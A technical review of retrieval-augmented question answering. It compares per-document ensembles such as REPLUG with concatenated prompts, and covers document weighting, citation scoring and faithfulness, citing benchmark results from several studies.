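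These gains measure overlap with the documents the reader received, so they are closer to measuring faithfulness than most results from retriever training. They also fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that readers memorise less when their training passages contain the answer. But Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of a passage doesn't make the reply correct, and suggest a question-answering system should more readily disregard passages that lack the answer.

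The guide's own probabilities reflect how closely a passage matches the question and answer, not how much the passage contributed to the reader's output. Using the guide to find sources for a finished answer would be post-rationalisation, as in the "Berlin" example.

### Scoring relevance separately

*RE-RAG* (Kim and Lee, 2024) replaces the retriever's scores with those of a relevance estimator, a T5 model that processes the question and a passage together and outputs "true" or "false". A passage's score, R, is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of both words. To marginalise, the system weights each passage in proportion to its odds, R/(1 − R).

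Two passages with R values of 0.02 and 0.01 get weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, even though neither looks relevant. The system also has the original R values, so it can detect this and either decline to answer or use the model's memory instead. Kim and Lee report that the system can identify unanswerable questions while keeping most of its accuracy on the rest.

The estimator learns without labels for relevant passages. Its target weights come from the probabilities the reader assigns to the reference answer, as in the uniform-prior objective that Sachan, Reddy and colleagues tested. This target determines only the relative weights, and no other part of the published losses sets the overall level of R. The absolute scores may still be meaningful because useless passages look similar across questions, but the training doesn't guarantee that.

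Better weights removed most of the gap between marginalising and fusing. The systems below all combine 25 passages, and the fusing reader uses the retriever trained on attention scores:

| Reader | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 base | Fusing | 48.6 | 67.4 |
| T5 base | Marginalising with the estimator | 49.9 | 68.2 |
| T5 large | Fusing | 53.9 | 71.2 |
| T5 large | Marginalising with the estimator | 54.0 | 70.2 |

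In the closest earlier comparison, by Sachan, Patwary and colleagues, fusing scored 3.3 points higher than marginalising on Natural Questions and more than 8 points higher on TriviaQA. Much of marginalising's deficit may therefore have come from poor weights, at least for questions that one passage can answer. The estimator also gives marginalising an advantage, because it is a second model as large as the reader and picks its 25 passages from 100. A fusing reader might also improve if it received those 25.

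Kim and Lee also tried the weights with language models that they didn't train for the task. Llama 3 70B scored 39.5 on Natural Questions when it marginalised over ten passages using the attention-trained retriever's scores, compared with 46.8 with the same passages concatenated in one prompt. It scored 50.8 when it marginalised using the estimator's passages and weights. They conclude that a retriever's scores can be good for ranking but poor as weights. The evidence is mixed, because the estimator changed the passages as well as the weights, and on TriviaQA the smaller Llama 3 8B did better when it marginalised with the retriever's scores (63.8) than with a concatenated prompt (57.6).

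### Scoring contribution while the model writes

A fused reader can also produce a separate score for each document as it writes. Albarede and colleagues label the documents in the prompt with unusual tokens such as "AA" and "BB". At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and they look up the logits for the labels. The model never outputs the labels, but a higher logit for "AA" is meant to show that the first document contributed more to the current word.

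Raw logits are a poor guide, because models assign higher logits to some tokens and some positions in the prompt regardless of the documents' content. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a document's label a logit of 4 if the reference answer cites that document and 2 if the document is in the prompt but uncited. The system cites a document for a sentence when the label's logit exceeds 3 on more than three-quarters of the sentence's tokens. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the system scored 70.9 with fine-tuning and 55.1 with raw logits on a benchmark that averages answer correctness, appropriate refusals and citation support.

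The training and tests don't establish the paper's claim that the scores capture the causal influence of each document. The training targets come from reference citations, so the model learns which documents an annotator would cite. The benchmark checks whether the cited documents support the answer, not whether the model relied on them. A model that answered from memory could still learn to give the right label a high logit.

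The same problem affects the comparison with a removal method, which runs the model with and without the documents and measures how the labels' probabilities change. The removal method scored 50.4 on ASQA and took nearly twice as long. But it could correctly detect that a supporting document made no difference, and it would then lose points on this benchmark for leaving out the citation. A test of contribution would remove the highest-scoring documents and measure whether the answer's own probability falls.

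*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns from many examples to predict the effect of removing each source from attention weights alone. It performs about as well as a method that uses much more computation by repeatedly removing sources for every new answer. However, attention weights don't capture how the effect of removing one source depends on the others, as it does when two pages state the same fact. The paper therefore calls attention "an imperfect proxy" for attribution.

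## Whether the comparison holds for current language models

Most of the reader models compared so far were BART or T5 models trained to combine documents in one particular way. Few users of current decoder-only models could retrain them, so the choice between marginalising and fusing is mostly a choice of prompt. A system can marginalise by prompting the model with each document separately and averaging its predictions (a per-document ensemble), or fuse by concatenating the documents in one prompt.

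Chen and colleagues compared readers with different training. A fair test is now easier because a researcher can run one model both ways without training it for either.

### REPLUG's weighted sum

In *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used per-document ensemble to add retrieval to models available only through a provider's interface, such as GPT-3 and Codex. They used a separate prompt for each document because a model's context window, the maximum length of its input, limited how many documents would fit in one prompt.

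The system puts each of the k documents in front of its own copy of the question and the answer so far, and runs the model k times. It then takes a weighted sum of the predictions for the next token:

$$p(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})=\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}\lambda(z,x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1}),\qquad \lambda(z,x)=\frac{e^{s(z,x)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{s(z',x)}}$$

Here s(z, x) is the cosine similarity between the document's vector and the question's. This is the RAG-Token formula with a reader not trained for it.

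With ten Wikipedia passages, REPLUG raised Codex's exact match on Natural Questions from 40.6 to 44.7, and on TriviaQA from 73.6 to 76.8. Shi, Min and colleagues also list another group's results for Codex with ten concatenated passages, 44.2 and 76.0. These leads of less than one point mean little because the two groups may have used different prompts. In the conference version of *REPLUG*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2024) left out this comparison and added a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which rose from 29.0 to 36.1 on Natural Questions. They acknowledge that it is unclear when the model relies on the retrieved text and when on its own parameters.

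### Why REPLUG's weights are nearly equal

A cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much the softmax can favour one document over another. If one document scores 0.8 and another 0.7, the ratio of their weights is e^0.1, or about 1.11. If ten documents have scores spread evenly from 0.8 down to 0.7, the best gets 10.5% of the weight and the worst 9.5%. Even in the most extreme case, with one document at 1 and nine at −1, the best document gets only 45%.

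Dividing the scores by a number below one, called a temperature, would widen the gaps. At a temperature of 0.1, the ten evenly spread documents would get weights between 5.8% and 15.7%. The published formula for answering has no temperature, and the usage instructions for REPLUG's released code don't set one, though the code could still apply one by default.

Nearly equal document weights can make an ensemble less faithful. Suppose someone asks when Tower Bridge opened, and only one of ten retrieved documents gives the date. The retriever scores that document 0.8 and the others 0.7. With the useful document, the model gives "1894" a probability of 0.9 and "1886", the year construction began, 0.02. With any of the others, it relies on imprecise knowledge from training and gives "1894" a probability of 0.02 and "1886" 0.25, so the weighted average favours "1886".

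| Temperature | Weight of the useful document | "1894" | "1886" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 1, the ensemble outputs the wrong date from memory, although the model gave the right date when it read the document containing it. Each of the nine unhelpful documents gives the model another chance to answer from memory.

### Training the retriever with a frozen model

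Shi, Min and colleagues also trained REPLUG's retriever without changing the language model. They took 800,000 stretches of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and used the first half of each as the query. GPT-3 Curie then scored how well each of 20 retrieved documents helped to predict the second half. The retriever's distribution and its target are

$$P_R(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(z,x)/\gamma}}{\sum_{z'}e^{s(z',x)/\gamma}},\qquad Q(z\mid x,y)=\frac{e^{P_{LM}(y\mid z,x)/\beta}}{\sum_{z'}e^{P_{LM}(y\mid z',x)/\beta}}$$

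where γ and β are temperatures, both apparently 0.1. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between P_R and Q. In the conference version, the divergence takes Q as the reference distribution, and each document's score then rises in proportion to Q − P_R. This resembles the update in marginalising, but the target ignores the document's prior, as in the uniform-prior objective that Sachan, Reddy and colleagues tested. The 2023 version has the two distributions in the opposite order. The Codex results are identical in both, so the change may correct only the description.

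The training can't have used exactly this formula for Q. If Curie gave each of 128 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole continuation would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Every exponent would be practically zero, so every document would have the same target. The training presumably used a logarithm or a per-token average instead.

The trained retriever raised Codex's scores a little further, to 45.5 on Natural Questions and 77.3 on TriviaQA. The gain may come mostly from retrieving better documents, because the answering formula shrinks the score differences that training at a temperature of 0.1 produced.

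### Tests with the same model and documents

The most recent matched test is the one by Corallo and Papotti, whose per-document method usually beat a concatenated prompt. Their method runs the model once with each document and once with none. It then adjusts the score of every possible next token v:

$$\hat{s}_k(v)=(1+\beta)\,s_k(v)-\beta\,s_0(v)+\gamma\log r_k$$

Here s_k(v) is the model's raw score for the token with document k, s_0(v) is its score with no document, and r_k is the document's relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. The subtraction penalises tokens that the model would have favoured without the document, which discourages answers from memory. The last term acts as a document weight. With γ at 2.5, it favours a document with a relevance of 0.9 over one with a relevance of 0.3 by about 16 to 1, a larger ratio than REPLUG's weights can give.

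Corallo and Papotti also tried a weighted sum in place of the highest adjusted score, which brings the method much closer to marginalising. The table below lists the results with those of the other comparisons, newest first. Scores can't be compared between studies because the prompts, documents and scoring rules differ.

| Comparison | Model | Documents | Dataset | Weighted sum | Concatenated prompt |
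|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corallo and Papotti, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | Natural Questions | 87 | 79 |
| | | | HotpotQA | 56 | 66 |
| *Entropy-Based Decoding*, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 5 | Natural Questions | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| | | | TriviaQA | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| *FlashRAG*, 2024 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5 | Natural Questions | 28.9 | 35.1 |
| | | | TriviaQA | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| | | | HotpotQA (F1) | 31.2 | 35.3 |
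| *REPLUG*, 2023 | Codex | 10 | Natural Questions | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| | | | TriviaQA | 76.8 | 76.0 |

All of these scores measure whether answers are correct. None measures whether the documents support an answer or whether the model relied on them.

The ceiling on an average predicts the pattern in Corallo and Papotti's results. The weighted sum did better on Natural Questions, where one passage usually has the answer, and worse on HotpotQA, where questions need two. Choosing the highest score instead of summing raised the HotpotQA score from 56 to 64, close to the concatenated prompt's 66. Corallo and Papotti suggest that this lets one document determine a word and another the next, without both having to support the same word. In one example, the model took a linking name from one document and the final answer from another.

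These gaps need some caution. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per dataset. If the samples were independent, the 95% margins of error on the gaps would be about 10 points for Natural Questions and 13 for HotpotQA, though using the same questions for both methods probably narrows them. The weighted sum may also still subtract the no-document score, which REPLUG does not do. The model used in the test is not named, but the accompanying scores match those for Llama.

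In the same experiments, when Corallo and Papotti removed the relevance term, so that all 90 documents had equal weight, Llama's score fell from 85 to 52 on Natural Questions and from 64 to 46 on HotpotQA. When they kept the relevance term but removed the subtraction, the scores fell to 70 and 53. Removing the subtraction lowered the scores of Mistral NeMo, a slightly larger model, by only one point on each dataset, so that model may have been less likely to answer from memory.

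They also report gains over a concatenated prompt with Qwen3-8B, including a rise from 25.3 to 33.3 on MuSiQue. That test added two unrelated documents to the original one for each question, so a single document may have held all the evidence. It therefore measures how well the model ignores irrelevant text more than how well it combines documents.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared REPLUG with a concatenated prompt in *FlashRAG*, a toolkit that runs many retrieval methods under common settings. According to the documentation for FlashRAG, both used the same model, retriever, default prompt and number of documents. The results without any documents make the comparison more informative:

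| Dataset | No documents | REPLUG | Concatenated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 |
| TriviaQA | 55.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | 28.4 | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| PopQA (F1) | 21.7 | 27.8 | 36.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (F1) | 33.9 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| WebQuestions | 18.8 | 20.2 | 15.7 |

On the first four datasets, REPLUG's score lies between the model's scores from memory and with concatenated documents. One would expect this if flat weights let the model's memory dilute the evidence, although Jin and colleagues didn't test that explanation. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several documents, retrieval made the model much less accurate with both REPLUG and concatenation.

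### Weighting documents by the model's certainty

*Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* replaces the retriever's weights with ones that depend on the model's predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and is zero when one token has all the probability. If H_j is the entropy of the next-token prediction with document j, the document's weight is

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-H_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-H_i/\tau}}$$

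with τ set to 0.1 or 0.25. At 0.25, a document that gives an entropy of 0.3 gets about 120 times the weight of one that gives 1.5. The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves, so it multiplies predictions where marginalising adds them. The paper reports that the two versions performed similarly.

Averaged over four datasets and three document counts, REPLUG scored 1.3 to 1.6 points below a concatenated prompt for three of the four models, and 1.0 point above it for Mistral 7B. With entropy weights, the ensemble scored 1.0 to 4.3 points above a concatenated prompt for every model. Better weights turned a small average deficit into a small lead, as they did when Kim and Lee replaced a retriever's scores with a relevance estimator's.

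The retriever also affected how evenly REPLUG weighted the documents. These tests used DPR, whose scores can differ by far more than cosine similarities can. With Llama 2 7B, REPLUG scored 23.9 on Natural Questions whether it used 5, 10 or 20 documents, while equal weights scored 14.9, 13.5 and 12.8 respectively. REPLUG's constant score suggests that a few top documents had nearly all of the weight.

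Certainty is still an imperfect sign that a document was useful. If the model knows an answer from memory, its entropy is low with every document, so the weights don't show which one supports the answer. A document that plainly states a falsehood can also produce a very certain prediction. *Entropy-Based Decoding* addresses the first problem by subtracting a prediction made without documents, much as Corallo and Papotti do. This raised Llama 2 7B's average gain over the concatenated prompt from 2.5 to 11.7 points, but made almost no difference for Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

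### Position effects and distracting passages

Models often make less use of documents in the middle of a concatenated prompt. In another experiment, *Entropy-Based Decoding* placed one passage with the answer among 9 or 19 similar passages without it. With a concatenated prompt, all four models did much worse when the useful passage was neither first nor last. The entropy-weighted ensemble did better than the concatenated prompt at almost every position.

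REPLUG did poorly in this test, no better than an ensemble with equal weights. The retriever was Contriever, which Shi, Min and colleagues also used. It scored the useful passage as more similar to the question than the distracting ones in only about 57% of cases, so sharper weights might not have helped much. Reading passages separately removes the effect of position, but the system still needs a way to identify which passage is reliable.

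The order of the documents also affects whether they support what a model writes. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) used an entailment checker to compare each sentence of a summary with each document, and took the highest score. Across six datasets, summaries from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B tended to be most faithful to the first document, or to the first and last, and less faithful to those in the middle. Faithfulness also fell when Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents to the middle.

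The checker is only roughly accurate. When Wan and colleagues compared this way of scoring with human labels, its balanced accuracy was 63.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A GPT-4o judge that read all the documents at once did about as well (64.1%), but its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points when they reordered the documents. They therefore recommend checking each document separately, although this can miss support spread over two documents.

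Reading the input in parts didn't solve the problem for the summaries themselves. Wan and colleagues tried hierarchical merging, which summarises parts of the input separately and then combines the summaries, and incremental updating, which revises one summary as the model reads further. Both made the summaries less faithful, while telling the model to attend to a certain part of the input helped moderately. This is rare evidence about whether the sources support the output, rather than whether the output is correct, and it favours reading the documents together. It applies only loosely to per-document ensembles, because each extra round of writing can add errors that a weighted sum of predictions would not.

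### Encoding documents separately for one decoder

Some methods for decoder-only models resemble Fusion-in-Decoder in that they process documents separately, then let the model attend to all of them as it writes the answer. Before answering, a decoder-only model computes vectors for every token of the prompt and stores them in a key–value cache. Parallel context windows, a method from 2023, prevents documents from attending to one another during this step. Adaptive parallel encoding (APE) also fills a separate cache for each document, then adjusts the attention so that the merged caches behave more like one ordinary prompt.

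APE did badly in Corallo and Papotti's tests. With Mistral NeMo, it scored 27 on HotpotQA and 38 on Natural Questions, while the concatenated prompt scored 64 and 76. A likely reason is that FiD's decoder learned in training to use separately encoded passages, whereas APE requires no training. Corallo and Papotti developed a competing method, so their figures may not show APE at its best.

The main attraction of separate encoding is speed, because a system can compute each document's cache in advance and reuse it for every question. Corallo and Papotti's method, which keeps the caches separate, cut the wait for the first token from 25.5 seconds to 0.14 in their largest test. But the caches for 1,222 short passages took up about 11 gigabytes. At that rate, the 21 million passages that Lewis and colleagues used would need about 190 terabytes.

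Compressing the retrieved text can reduce this computation. In *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023) trained models to turn up to 2,048 tokens into 50 vectors that can replace the text in a later prompt. In a retrieval test modelled on REPLUG's, these vectors improved the prediction of ordinary text 1.5 times as much as plain passages that took up the same space. The test didn't measure whether the vectors preserve names and dates, which would matter for a faithful answer.

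### What an ensemble needs from the model

A per-document ensemble runs the model once for each document at every step of the answer. On a single graphics processor, this can add little time because the runs happen in parallel. The ensemble in *Entropy-Based Decoding* took 11% longer per token than a concatenated prompt with five documents and 16% longer with 20. Through a provider's interface, the overhead can be much higher because the system has to add each chosen token to all the prompts before requesting the next one. A ten-token answer from ten documents would take 100 calls.

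The sum also requires the model's probabilities. Corallo and Papotti note that their method can't run on models whose providers return only text, or probabilities for only a few candidate tokens. If a provider returns only the top five tokens for each document, a token that ranks sixth under every document is left out of the sum, even if its average probability would have been competitive.

Voting over finished answers, as Lee, Park and Lim did, avoids this problem. If a_j is the answer from document j, the system chooses

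$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,\mathbf{1}[a_j=y]$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one if document j led to answer y and zero otherwise. The winner can differ from RAG-Sequence's answer, because a vote ignores how probable each answer was. Suppose one document gives "1894" a probability of 0.9 and "1886" 0.05, while two others give "1886" 0.40 and "1894" 0.35. With equal weights, "1886" wins the vote by two to one, but "1894" wins the weighted average by 0.53 to 0.28. Sampling several answers from each document would bring the vote closer to the average, at the price of more calls.

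Voting has one advantage for faithfulness. The system can instruct the model to reply "not stated" when a document lacks the answer, then discard those replies. In the earlier example with ten documents, this would remove the nine unhelpful replies and leave "1894" as the only answer. This works only if the model follows the instruction and doesn't answer from memory, and if the system recognises "1894" and "30 June 1894" as the same answer.

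A related method, SuRe, generates a candidate answer from each passage and then ranks the candidates. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it scored higher than a concatenated prompt on PopQA (48.1 vs. 36.7) but lower on HotpotQA (33.4 vs. 35.3). SuRe used its own prompt, so part of the difference may come from the wording. Ranking can't recover an answer that needs two documents if no candidate contains it.

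### Combining a document-based answer with memory

Some recent work fuses the documents with the model's memory, which is a different problem. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, GuarantRAG. The model first answers from memory. A second copy, trained to prefer the retrieved text to the memory-based answer, then writes an answer from the documents. The system splits this second answer into short factual segments. As the original model writes the final answer, the system finds the segment closest to the current sentence and adds that segment's vector, scaled by a constant, to the model's internal state.

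Zhao and colleagues report that their joint decoding works better than putting both answers into one prompt. They argue that a model given both answers tends to fall back on what it learned in training. But both methods start from a single document-based answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model should process the documents separately or together to produce that answer.

With Qwen3-8B, 15.7% of GuarantRAG's claims lacked factual support, compared with 32.6% for standard retrieval. Its average score across five datasets was 73.0, compared with 60.0 for standard retrieval. The extra training accounts for some of the improvement. The final answer also takes its structure from the model's memory by design, so a low rate of unsupported claims doesn't show that the documents determined the answer.

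When Qwen3-14B used its reasoning mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, standard retrieval raised its average score from 59.5 to 64.0 but also raised its rate of unsupported claims from 32.9% to 34.7%. Without that mode, retrieval lowered the rate from 35.8% to 30.4%. A model can therefore give more correct answers while making more unsupported claims, which is a reason not to infer faithfulness from the accuracy scores in the matched tests.

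### Models of 2026

The matched tests used older models than the ones people use now. Corallo and Papotti published theirs in January 2026, but their models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 8 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and Lee's largest model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. No published test seems to compare a weighted sum with a concatenated prompt on a leading 2026 model. None seems to measure both support and reliance in that comparison on a model of any size.

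Some of the older findings should still hold. The ceiling on an average is mathematical, so a better model can't remove it when a prediction needs two documents at once. A stronger model could get around part of it by writing out intermediate facts first, as in the opening-dates example. Reasoning models do this routinely, which might help token-level ensembles with multi-document questions. It would also multiply the computation they need, since a 2,000-token chain of reasoning over ten documents requires 20,000 predictions.

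Other findings may not hold for current models. Shi, Min and colleagues used separate prompts because prompt length was limited, but that limit matters much less when a concatenated prompt can hold 90 documents. Wan and colleagues measured position effects in models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may use the middle of a prompt better.

Greater knowledge in the model could make a plain ensemble less faithful. Longpre and colleagues found that larger T5 models repeated memorised answers more often. If the same holds for current models, a run with an unhelpful document would assign a higher probability to a memorised answer, which would then count for more in the weighted sum. However, current models are also better at following instructions to answer only from a document, which would reduce this effect.
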